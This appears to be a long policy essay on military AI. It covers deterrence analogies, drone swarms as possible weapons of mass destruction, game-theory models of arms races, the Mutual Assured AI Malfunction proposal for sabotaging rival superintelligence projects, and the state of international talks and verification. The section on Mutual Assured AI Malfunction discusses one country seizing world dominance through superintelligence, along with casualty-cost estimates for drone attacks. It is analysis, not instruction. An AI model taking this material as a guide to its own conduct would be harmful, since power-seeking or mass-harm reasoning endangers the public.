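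Several other conditions help. Leaders know from Hiroshima, Nagasaki and decades of tests what nuclear weapons do. Radar and satellites can usually show where a missile came from. Only nine countries have the weapons, according to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026). Silos, bombers and submarines are also large enough for rivals to count, although analysts could miscount badly before they had satellites, as they did with the imaginary missile gap. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a nuclear attack crosses an unmistakable line and that both sides understand what would follow.

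Even with all these conditions in place, nuclear weapons may deter only the worst attacks. According to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), they seem to deter major nuclear attacks on a country's homeland, but scholars disagree strongly about whether they help a country coerce others.

### AI weapons under the same conditions

Drones should survive a surprise attack fairly well, because an army can hide thousands of them in ordinary buildings. But retaliation with the surviving drones would do far less damage than nuclear retaliation. Suppose a country has 10,000 long-range drones and a surprise attack destroys 90 percent of them. If the country launches the remaining 1,000 and air defences stop three-quarters of those, 250 get through. With 50 kilograms of explosive each, they would carry 12.5 tonnes in total, less than a thousandth of the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb. Accurate drones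 can badly damage refineries or airfields with that much explosive, but a government could expect to survive the attack.

Shared software creates another weakness. If all 10,000 drones run the same program, an enemy who finds one serious flaw in it might disable most of them at once, wherever they are hidden. Using several different programs would reduce this risk, but the country would have to test and update each one.

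The effects of AI weapons are also hard to know in advance. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, said governments can't easily tell whose swarming software is better without a war. They can count ships and tanks, he said, and decide not to fight a country that has more of them. If two countries both believe they have the better software, both may be more willing to fight.

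Luckey's argument, as the Times explained it, is that neither side would risk a war if both knew what the machines could do. A country could demonstrate its software to a rival, but this might help the rival find a way to defeat it, whereas watching a nuclear test does not help anyone stop a later explosion. A demonstration could also go out of date quickly. Ukraine, for example, eliminated more than half of the advantage of Russia's jet-powered drones within about three months.

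Drones can also make it harder to identify an attacker. In September 2019, drones and missiles hit two major Saudi oil facilities. The Houthis in Yemen claimed responsibility, while the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied involvement. Investigators can study wreckage, but many drones contain the same commercial parts. In an open war such as the one in Ukraine, the sender is usually obvious.

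AI weapons will also have many more owners than nuclear weapons. The Times names Turkey and Pakistan among countries that could develop new capabilities as the technology spreads. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, notes that drone designs, explosives, computer chips and open-source AI models are already widely available and fairly easy to hide. Nine nuclear powers form 36 possible pairs of rivals, while fifty countries with autonomous weapons would form 1,225. In each pair, both countries would need some understanding of what the other would tolerate.

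Counting the weapons would reveal little about their autonomy, which depends on software. A country could update 1,000 semi-autonomous drones to make them autonomous without changing how they look in satellite photographs.

The largest difference may be that countries already use AI-backed weapons. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the next use would clearly break with the past. Armies launch drones every day, and launching a slightly more autonomous one does not cross any obvious threshold.

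### Deterrence by making attacks fail

AI weapons could still prevent some wars through denial, by convincing a government that its attack would fail. Scharre observes that the front lines in Ukraine have become static, partly because drones let defenders spot troops gathering for an assault and prepare for it. Ukraine also largely neutralised Russia's Black Sea fleet with drone boats that cost a few tens of millions of dollars in total and sank or damaged warships worth hundreds of millions. A government planning to send an invasion fleet across the Taiwan Strait might reasonably expect similar losses.

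Luckey told the Times that conflicts between superpowers would "deteriorate" if companies could build weapons that deter war effectively enough. The great powers already have nuclear weapons, so AI weapons would add little to the deterrence of an all-out war. They could do more to deter a limited war that leaders think they can fight without using nuclear weapons. This is a better argument for Luckey's view than the one about mutually assured destruction.

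But denial also requires the attacker to recognise the danger beforehand. Russia did not expect Ukraine to resist so effectively in 2022, and it has kept fighting since discovering its mistake. China could also use its own drones to overwhelm Taiwan's defences. Luckey sells the weapons he was defending, and the best evidence for his claim is the war in Ukraine, where cheap drones helped stall Russia's invasion but did not prevent it.

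### Automatic nuclear retaliation

The phrase "mutually automated destruction" would apply more literally to two countries that let machines launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union came close to this with Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", a system it designed to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed its leaders. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* describes how Perimeter would bypass the normal chain of command and give launch authority directly to the officer on duty, so a person would still make the final decision.

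Moscow kept Perimeter secret from the United States, so it could not deter an American attack. Former Soviet officers reportedly said that the system was meant to influence Soviet leaders instead. Leaders who trusted it to retaliate after their deaths had less reason to launch missiles on an uncertain warning.

*Automating Nuclear Threats in the Age of AI* (Schwartz, Horowitz and Panda, 2026) discusses how a government could use automation more openly, to make its threats more believable. An enemy may doubt that a president would order an attack likely to get the president's own country destroyed. Handing the decision to a machine could reduce that doubt, because the machine would attack regardless of that risk. This also makes the machine dangerous after a false alarm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses Perimeter as an example of a commitment that leaders would have little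 chance to override once it was triggered.

### Two games that produce the same race

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do, offers two simple explanations for why rivals keep building weapons. In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by building weapons, whether or not the other does. The table shows invented scores, with the American score first and the Chinese second. Higher scores are better.

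| Prisoner's dilemma | China restrains itself | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains itself | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the US scores 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If China builds, the US scores 2 by building and 1 by holding back. Building is always one point better, and the same is true for China. Both therefore build and score 2 each, although each would score 3 if both held back.

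In an assurance game, both countries would rather avoid the race. They might think the weapons are so expensive and prone to dangerous accidents that even being the only one to build them is worse than neither country building them.

| Assurance game | China restrains itself | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains itself | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| US builds | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here the best choice for the US depends on the probability, *p*, that it assigns to China holding back. Its expected payoff is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from building, so restraint is better when *p* is above one half. If the US thinks there is a 60 percent chance that China is holding back, it should do the same. At 40 percent, it should build, even though it does not want a race.

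Each side needs much more trust if falling behind would be a disaster. If the score for holding back while the other side builds drops from 1 to −6, restraint is better only when *p* is above eight-ninths, or about 89 percent. A government that fears losing a war over Taiwan in a few days could therefore build weapons even if it thought China was probably telling the truth.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who helped create Project Maven, told the Times that the race he had helped start kept him up at night. His fear closely resembles the assurance game. He warned that countries might field "untested, unsafe and unproven systems" because each feels that the other is hiding something.

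The prisoner's dilemma better fits officials who want to win. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, said in March 2026 that the United States would win the AI race. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a similar analysis of the race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work as well as people. It argues that states will keep racing even if catastrophe is likely, because they consider certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty worse. This reasoning is weaker for drones, since a country that falls a year behind in drone wingmen would not automatically lose its sovereignty.

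Outsiders cannot tell which game two governments are playing just by watching their factories, because both sides may end up building weapons in either game. Officials may not know either, and different parts of one government may disagree. The Chinese embassy's spokesman called for "a prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI, but China would benefit from saying this in either game.

### Which remedies fit which game

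In an assurance game, reliable information can be enough to persuade a country to stop building weapons, without any threat or payment. If Washington saw a 40 percent chance that China was holding back, and inspections raised that estimate to 60 percent, the US would do better to stop building. Fujimoto and Benz recommend confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through transparency and cooperation instead of fixed limits on weapons. For example, two armed forces might tell each other how they test autonomous weapons and when they plan large exercises with them.

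The information has to be reported honestly, and the people who interpret it must have no reason to distort it. In the 1980s the Soviet Union used a system called VRYAN to estimate the likelihood of a surprise American attack from signs such as the amount of blood in blood banks. Scharre says that Soviet intelligence officers had an incentive to file reports, so the system received bogus data. More information like this would have made an assurance game worse.

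Technical devices could also make a promise of restraint easier to believe. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests geofencing, a lock that makes a system work only in certain places. A geofence mainly has to detect its location, although an enemy might still try to spoof its navigation. This is much simpler than blocking only first strikes, because that lock would have to determine who had started a war, and each side would have a reason to try to fool it.

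In a prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by building even when it knows its rival is holding back, so better information does not solve the problem. The reward for building has to change. Suppose an agreement imposes a two-point penalty on a country caught building while the other holds back. If inspectors catch the builder with probability *q*, its expected score falls from 4 to 4 − 2*q*. Holding back scores 3 when the rival also holds back, so it is the better choice if inspectors catch more than half of all violations.

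The two countries would then be in something like an assurance game, so they would still need to trust each other. Under automatic degradation, another speculative idea in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a weapon would lock or destroy itself if its owner carried out a first strike or broke another promise. Governments would have to accept the risk that a fault or an enemy's trick could disable their weapons when they needed them.

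Countries also play these games many times. In the prisoner's dilemma, a country that breaks an agreement scores 4 instead of 3 in the first year. If its rival notices and starts building, both countries score 2 in every later year, one point less than if they had kept the agreement. A patient government therefore does worse by cheating if its rival will notice soon. But if the rival takes five years to notice, the country that cheated has already gained five extra points.

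Rivals that both want to avoid a race can also end up in one because each makes an exception for itself. An interviewee of the Future of Life Institute (2017), a group concerned with catastrophic technologies, imagined a government proposing to avoid a race if its rival would "just relax" while the government made its own weapons more accurate.

### Electricity, adoption and speed

Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, rejects the idea of an AI arms race. He told the Times that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, with uses in almost every field, and that nobody describes the spread of electricity as an arms race. In his view, AI is changing armed forces the way electricity, computers or the airplane did.

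The comparison with electricity fits much of what the Pentagon and the PLA are buying, such as software that translates documents, predicts when equipment will break or moves data between systems. It also explains why governments could not realistically ban military AI altogether. But countries have had arms races in particular weapons that depended on general-purpose technologies. Europe's air forces raced to build bombers in the 1930s, even though airplanes also carried mail and passengers. The US and China could likewise compete over drone wingmen even if AI became as widespread as electricity.

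Scharre also doubts that this is an arms race in the usual sense. According to the summary of his interview, he calls it an "adoption competition" and notes that AI accounts for only about 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget. He argues that armed forces benefit most from working out how to use a new technology, not from getting it first or having the best version. The tank's usefulness, for example, depended on an army's ideas about how to use it.

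The 1 percent figure predates the Pentagon's 2027 budget request. The $53.6 billion requested for autonomy, drones and contested logistics would be about 3.6 percent of the $1.5 trillion total. Much of that money would pay for things other than AI, and Congress seems likely to approve only a small part of it. Spending is also a poor measure of software, because copying a program onto another 10,000 drones costs very little. Scharre's argument about adoption is stronger than the 1 percent figure, and it fits both the PLA's short software experiments and the Pentagon's trouble turning drone trials into large orders.

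Scharre does worry about an arms race in speed. If one side lets machines make bad decisions quickly, the other may feel it has to respond at the same pace. He compares this with high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within milliseconds and have sometimes caused sudden market crashes. A stock exchange can halt trading when prices swing too wildly, but nobody has the authority to pause a war. In terms of the two games, a general might prefer to keep people in control but still remove them for fear that the enemy has already done so.

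### Whether swarms are weapons of mass destruction

The nuclear comparison would be much closer if drone swarms could kill as many people as nuclear weapons. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told the Future of Life Institute that weaponised AI is a weapon of mass destruction. But Maas, Matteucci and Cooke argued in a book chapter on military AI and global catastrophes that limits on production and cost make swarms unlikely to cause such a catastrophe in the near term. They defined a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions of the world.

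Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, calculated the cost of an attack using small drones that cost $100 each and have a 50% chance of killing one person. Killing 100,000 people would take 200,000 drones, which would cost $20 million. He doubled this to $40 million to cover delivery. By comparison, an American Minuteman III missile with three nuclear warheads costs about $48.5 million.

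On Aguirre's assumptions, a million deaths would take two million drones and $400 million. Two million drones looked like a very large number when Maas and colleagues wrote. They cited a 2019 forecast that the world would buy only about 2,000 attack drones in the following decade. But they acknowledged that civilian factories were making around five million drones a year and that governments could choose to expand military production.

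The Pentagon estimates that Ukraine will produce six to seven million small attack drones in 2026, while President Zelensky's estimate is ten million. Ferguson expects Chinese manufacturers to produce 8 to 15 million drones of all kinds that year. At about 500,000 a month, Ukraine could make Aguirre's two million in four months. Limited production capacity is therefore no longer a good reason to rule out attacks on this scale.

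But Aguirre's other assumptions seem to overestimate what an attacker could do. Ferguson reports that Ukraine carried out more than 800,000 successful drone strikes in 2025 and aimed about a third of them at soldiers. That is roughly 270,000 strikes on people in a year, in the most intensive drone war so far, and many of those people survived. Most small drones can't fly far, so an attacker would have to bring huge numbers close to a city without anyone noticing. Delivery and air defences now seem to limit mass attacks more than drone production does.

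A swarm could also count as a weapon of mass destruction without killing a million people. Maas and colleagues quote Zachary Kallenborn, a specialist in drone warfare, who thinks swarms could cause as much death and destruction as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but less than most larger nuclear weapons. Maas and colleagues consider AI more dangerous when armed forces connect it to nuclear weapons and the systems that command them.

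### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a different adaptation of nuclear deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, rather than drones or other weapons. If one country made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They might begin with cyberattacks and could eventually bomb its data centres.

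The argument is that a country with the only superintelligence could invent weapons so quickly that its rivals' nuclear forces might no longer protect them. The rivals could not trust its promises, so they would rather risk a conflict than let it finish building the system. Large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage, so the rivals could sabotage them. If every government understands this, none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed, because sabotage would remove the extra reward for building alone in the prisoner's dilemma.

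Wildeford and Delaney object that MAIM lacks most of the conditions that make nuclear deterrence work. AI improves gradually, so a country's rivals might never agree that it has gone too far. Saboteurs may not know whether they will succeed, since a company can rebuild a data centre or move its work elsewhere. The threat of sabotage may also be hard to believe. In 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might decide that sabotage was more dangerous than an American lead.

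They also question whether superintelligence would let one country dominate the world. A rival might steal the model or stay only a few months behind, and it could protect its nuclear weapons well enough to retaliate.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM threatens to stop a project before it becomes dangerous. MAIM therefore doesn't require a force that survives a first strike, and sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who carried it out. Hendrycks and Khoja propose one fairly clear line, the point at which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. They expect superintelligence to take months or years from that point, long enough for rivals to react.

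This answers the objection about retaliation, but makes it even more important to see a rival's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's creators acknowledge. A government that sees too little might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, and that MAIM at least encourages governments to agree on inspections. They compare sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran five months after Hendrycks and Khoja wrote this, a discouraging example of how limited such efforts remain.

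Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) make another criticism in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary. Hendrycks and Khoja quote their point that a country that stops its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If sabotage has a 70 percent chance of success, a country that continues still has a 30 percent chance of keeping its project, while one that stops has none. The threat deters only if continuing brings some further penalty. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that rivals could increase the penalty in stages and force the country to spend heavily on protection. They also say MAIM would be useful even if it only slowed a determined rival.

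Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes relying on mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also proposes making the AI industry harder to disrupt. This strategy borrows more directly from nuclear deterrence, in which each side gains security by building forces that can survive an attack. MAIM instead requires AI projects to remain vulnerable so that the threat of sabotage works.

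## Attempts to agree on rules

The New York Times names one accord between the United States and China on military AI, and it concerns only nuclear weapons. After President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, the White House reported that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

This is a political statement, not a binding treaty, and it provides for no inspections or penalties. It covers only the decision to launch. If a president ordered a nuclear attack because an AI warning system mistook sunlit clouds for missiles, a person would still have made that decision. The leaders said nothing specific about drones or targeting software, only that both countries should develop military AI prudently.

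The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar promise in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match it. China agreed six months later and Russia did not. Washington and Beijing probably gave up little by making the promise, because neither was known to want a machine to make the decision.

In December 2024 Congress also made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders. The Trump administration inherited that law, but in late 2025 the United States and Russia voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, which passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The vote suggests that the administration was not eager to extend the Lima promise at the UN. It does not break that promise, because a government can keep people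 in charge of its own missiles and still refuse to discuss them there.

American and Chinese officials met formally in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI but issued no joint statement. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reports on a lecture in Beijing by Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute. Geiss said he wanted the two countries to discuss a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, said at the same event that China and the United States should lead the rule-making instead of waiting for Europe.

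Russia is further from an agreement with Washington. Fujimoto and Benz note that New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Without limits on warheads, the two governments are unlikely to agree first on limits for military software.

### The Geneva talks

The main negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its members restrict particular weapons by adding protocols. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had widely adopted them. Campaigners often cite this ban as a precedent.

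A group of government experts began formal meetings on autonomous weapons in 2017. The group and the treaty's conferences decide by consensus, so any one of the treaty's 128 members can block a decision. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters midway through the November 2026 conference. If all 98 were members, they would have more than the 86 votes needed for a two-thirds majority, but the treaty's consensus rule requires all 128 members to agree.

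The rule survives partly because it keeps the largest arms producers in the talks. A treaty without them would not cover most of the weapons described in the Times article. But these producers can also stay in the talks to prevent an agreement.

The group's drafts have two parts. The first would prohibit weapons that nobody could use lawfully, such as those that users can't aim at a specific military target or whose effects they can't limit. The second would regulate the rest, for example by restricting the types of target and the area and duration of an attack, and by requiring human judgement and control suited to the situation.

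A brigade might check that a road is closed to civilians, then send a drone to spend 20 minutes searching five kilometres of it for air-defence vehicles. The regulations could allow this. If the brigade sent the same drone to attack any vehicle it found in a city over a whole day, no commander could predict what it would hit, and the attack would probably breach the limits. Because the two missions differ mostly in their orders, banning particular models of drone would be a poor substitute for these limits.

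Critics of the first part object that the laws of war already prohibit such weapons. This is largely true, but an explicit ban would make it harder for a government to claim that its weapon was an exception.

### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions without consensus, and its members have voted on non-binding resolutions on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The first asked the UN secretary-general to collect governments' views, the second set up consultations in New York, and the third urged the Geneva group to finish its work with a view to negotiations.

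| Vote | In favour | Against | Abstained | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | In favour | Against |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | In favour | Against |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against |

The overall result hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, but the United States switched sides after Trump returned to office. China abstained in 2023 and 2025.

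The Assembly could also start treaty negotiations by majority vote. It did so for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed country has joined.

### What the three governments want

The United States argues that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. In 2023 it and six allies, including Britain and Japan, proposed draft articles that mostly spelled out how those laws apply, for example by barring the design of autonomous weapons to attack civilians. This could still be useful, because it would commit governments to a shared reading of the law. By November 2026 the United States wanted five more years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

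China says it supports a ban, but only on a very narrow class of weapons. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva group, it listed five characteristics of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, and it seems to mean that a weapon must have all five. Russia's V2U, the small drone that seems to choose its own targets, is a useful test of what that definition would cover.

| Characteristic in China's paper | Does the V2U have it? |
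|---|---|
| Enough explosive power to kill | Yes |
| No human control during the whole task | Apparently, in the versions with no modem |
| No way to stop it once it has started | Apparently, in the same versions |
| Kills regardless of the conditions and the target | Probably not, if it looks for certain types of object |
| Learns by itself and exceeds what people expected | No public evidence |

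The ban would probably not cover the V2U or any weapon with a working off switch. Few generals would want a weapon that met all five conditions, so China can support this ban without giving up anything it is known to be developing. The paper also proposes that other autonomous weapons remain under human control and comply with the laws of war, but this leaves open the harder question of how much control is enough.

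Russia has argued in its UN submissions that existing law is enough, that autonomous weapons may be more accurate than people, and that the discussion should stay within the CCW, where it has a veto. It did not publicly state a position before the November 2026 conference.

There is a serious argument that existing law is enough, because an indiscriminate attack is illegal whether a person or a program aims the weapon, and commanders remain responsible for what they launch. The Red Cross replies that the law does not sufficiently address the particular risks of autonomous weapons. For example, the law requires commanders to take feasible precautions but does not specify how long a drone may keep searching after anyone last looked at the area. An hour might be safe at sea but reckless near a market, so new rules could at least require the commander to set a time limit and justify it.

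### The autumn 2026 meetings

The Geneva experts adopted their final report in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report did not reflect all the experts' progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told Reuters that the United States and Russia had watered down the September text.

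The treaty's members then had to decide what to do with it at a conference from 16 to 20 November. On 22 October, 50 countries led by Ireland called for a strict negotiating mandate. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, details their plan.

| Proposal | Timetable | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland's group | 25 days of talks in 2027, then a draft protocol | Binding |
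| The conference chair | Two years | Binding |
| Britain, Germany and France | Not reported | Left open |
| United States | Five years | Non-binding |
| Final agreement | Two years | Left open |

Germany and France backed the Irish call, then joined Britain in proposing a text that left the legal status open. As their support shows, the number of countries "in favour" of a treaty depends on the question asked. Bot Mutiny cites a Red Cross count of more than 70 countries that wanted to start negotiating a legal instrument, while Stop Killer Robots later counted 98 that supported a binding one.

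Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning of the talks in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). A Western diplomat had told Reuters beforehand that Russia planned to stop the European Union, an observer, from speaking. Russia's objections forced organisers to cancel some formal meetings, and diplomats spent much of the last night arguing over a few words.

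The talks finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International, quotes a diplomat from a country that wanted new laws, who called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse". The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, was more positive. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces part of the ministry's press release, which describes a mandate to begin drafting an instrument. In its statement, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate a binding one.

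Both descriptions are fair. Two years is much closer to what supporters wanted than five, and members have now agreed to draft something. In *各国同意两年内制定监管致命自主武器协议*, the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026) quotes Thöni as saying the next stage will settle which weapons the laws of war require governments to ban and which they may regulate. But the consensus rule will still apply at the end, so Russia or the United States could accept two years of drafting and then reject the result.

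Some observers and former military officials want countries to prepare for talks outside the CCW. Governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions this way, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. Since 2025 the three Baltic states, Finland and Poland have left the mine treaty because they fear a Russian invasion. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure, particularly from countries that hope drones will make up for a shortage of soldiers.

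### The Pentagon's own rule

The most detailed public rule on American weapons is the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The word "appropriate" gives the armed forces wide discretion. A person can exercise judgement before launch, by choosing where, when and against what to use the weapon, and need not approve each attack. The directive therefore bans no type of autonomous weapon. It requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them.

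A version of Anduril's Altius that waits for an operator's approval is semi-autonomous and would not need this special review. A version that attacked vehicles by itself would normally need it, even with an operator watching. Supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against attacks are exempt, and the deputy defense secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need.

This procedure makes named officials responsible for a risky weapon, and it can catch faults before anyone depends on the weapon in battle. But the Pentagon is reviewing itself, mostly in secret, and a defense secretary can rewrite the directive without a vote. Congress requires the Pentagon to report changes to the directive and, through 2029, to report on the autonomous weapons it approves. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about whether rules the government can change by itself are enough.

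The directive's definitions were still in use in July 2026, when Noah Tan argued in Just Security against overhauling them. The Pentagon has since set up a working group on autonomous weapons, according to Bot Mutiny. Congress may also make changes. The Senate's draft defense policy bill contains dozens of pages of detailed rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, according to Horowitz and Kahn's article for the Council on Foreign Relations. They think some of these rules stem from confusion about the technology. A law would be harder for a defense secretary to discard than a directive, but detailed provisions could quickly become outdated.

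### Voluntary declarations

The United States once tried to spread similar practices abroad. It launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a final version that November, which dropped the first version's call for human control over nuclear weapons. More than 50 governments have endorsed the declaration. They promise, among other things, to test military AI, train its users, check that weapons are legal and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways.

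The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first two produced a call to action and then a "blueprint", each with about 60 signatories. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration.

| Text | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
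| Political Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | No | No |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | Yes | Yes | No |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | No | No | No |

None of these texts is binding, so refusing to sign does not prove that a country plans to behave worse than the signatories. It still matters that the two largest military powers would not accept even a voluntary text in 2026. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters at A Coruña that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to fall behind their opponents. If Brekelmans is right, a declaration without inspections or penalties will do little to restrain them.

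### Why inspectors can't see autonomy

Inspectors have solved some difficult problems in verifying nuclear arms agreements. A 1987 treaty required the Soviet Union to give up its SS-20 missiles but allowed it to keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz explain that inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so they gave different readings. The Soviet Union could not change those readings without changing the missile.

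A drone like the Altius may need only a few lines of code changed to attack without waiting for approval. Banning the onboard computer would also rule out terminal guidance. Checking for a radio would reveal little, because a drone with one might attack without using it, and a drone without one might be flying to fixed coordinates.

Inspectors could ask to read the software. They might not need to understand the whole neural network, because the step that waits for approval is usually ordinary code. But few armies would show an enemy how their drones recognise targets, since the enemy could use that information to build better decoys.

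A digital fingerprint, a short string of characters calculated from a program, would reveal less. Changing even one line of the program changes its fingerprint. An independent laboratory could approve a program, and inspectors could then check that the software on drones in a depot had the same fingerprint.

Suppose a depot holds 1,000 drones and the owner has put forbidden software on 50 of them. If inspectors check 45 at random, their chance of finding at least one is about

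1 − 0.95^45 ≈ 0.90, or 90 percent.

That would be an excellent result for missiles, which are hard to replace overnight. With drones, the owner could install approved software on all 1,000 before the inspection and reinstall the old software afterwards. The chance of detection would then be zero even if the inspectors checked every drone. Permanent software locks might prevent this, but they would also stop an army from updating its drones when the enemy changed its jamming or camouflage.

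Fujimoto and Benz note that, for AI in general, even researchers with full access to a neural network can't yet show conclusively what harm it might cause in a new situation. Inspectors could therefore confirm that a drone waits for its operator's approval to strike and still not know whether it would misidentify a fuel truck as a missile launcher when requesting that approval.

Drones captured in war can provide some evidence that inspections do not. Ukrainian investigators reported finding a list of target types in the code of the drones used around Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Investigators could examine captured drones in the same way to check compliance with a treaty that banned autonomous attacks on certain targets, such as people. But they would get the evidence only after an attack, usually from the victim's side, and encryption could easily prevent them from reading the code.

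### What governments could agree on instead

Governments could agree on how to test autonomous weapons without agreeing on how many to build. They might require tests against decoys, in bad weather and under jamming, and publish the conditions in which a weapon must not be used. This requires relatively little trust, because armies have their own reasons to want weapons that work. The main objection is that each country would judge its own test results. A drone can also pass a test in one environment and fail in another, and an enemy could learn from published failures where to attack.

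Fujimoto and Benz suggest starting with confidence-building measures of this kind because governments are still working out what they want from military AI, and the technology changes faster than negotiators can write a treaty. They also cite Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's argument that private companies, not governments, lead AI development. An agreement between armed forces might therefore miss much of the important work.

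A hotline for accidents would be simpler. If an autonomous ship fired by mistake, its owner could call the other side, admit the error and say what it was doing to stop more shots. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link in 1963 and in 1972 agreed on rules for avoiding incidents at sea. A similar agreement today could require uncrewed vessels to identify themselves by signal and keep a set distance from crewed ones. Other ships could check compliance without inspecting the vessels' software.

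A hotline works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China declined a call from the US defense secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A country whose weapon malfunctions may also need hours to find out what went wrong, and the other side might not believe its explanation. A hotline would therefore be more useful for preventing a second exchange of fire than the first.

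A more ambitious version of the moratorium that Geiss proposed could, for example, have the United States and China agree not to field swarms that choose their own targets. They would first have to define when a swarm counts as choosing its own targets, and each would then have to believe that the other had not secretly fielded one. Large exercises might reveal that a country has a swarm, but they would not show whether a person or the swarm had picked the targets.

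Human control of nuclear weapons is a more promising subject, because governments already broadly agree on it. Geiss listed keeping AI out of nuclear command among the principles that most countries accept, along with human control over force and respect for the laws of war. The United States and China could turn the Lima statement into a treaty, and Russia could join. Inspectors could not check the software, and no nuclear power would let them try. Countries could still keep the promise as long as their leaders do not want to hand the decision to use nuclear weapons to a machine.

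Rules for the systems that inform the decision would be harder to agree on. AI can help find a launch in satellite data, so a complete ban might leave leaders with less time to respond. A narrower agreement could require a second, independent source before any warning reaches a president as a confirmed attack. In 1983 the only such check was Stanislav Petrov's judgement, and another officer might have reported an attack.
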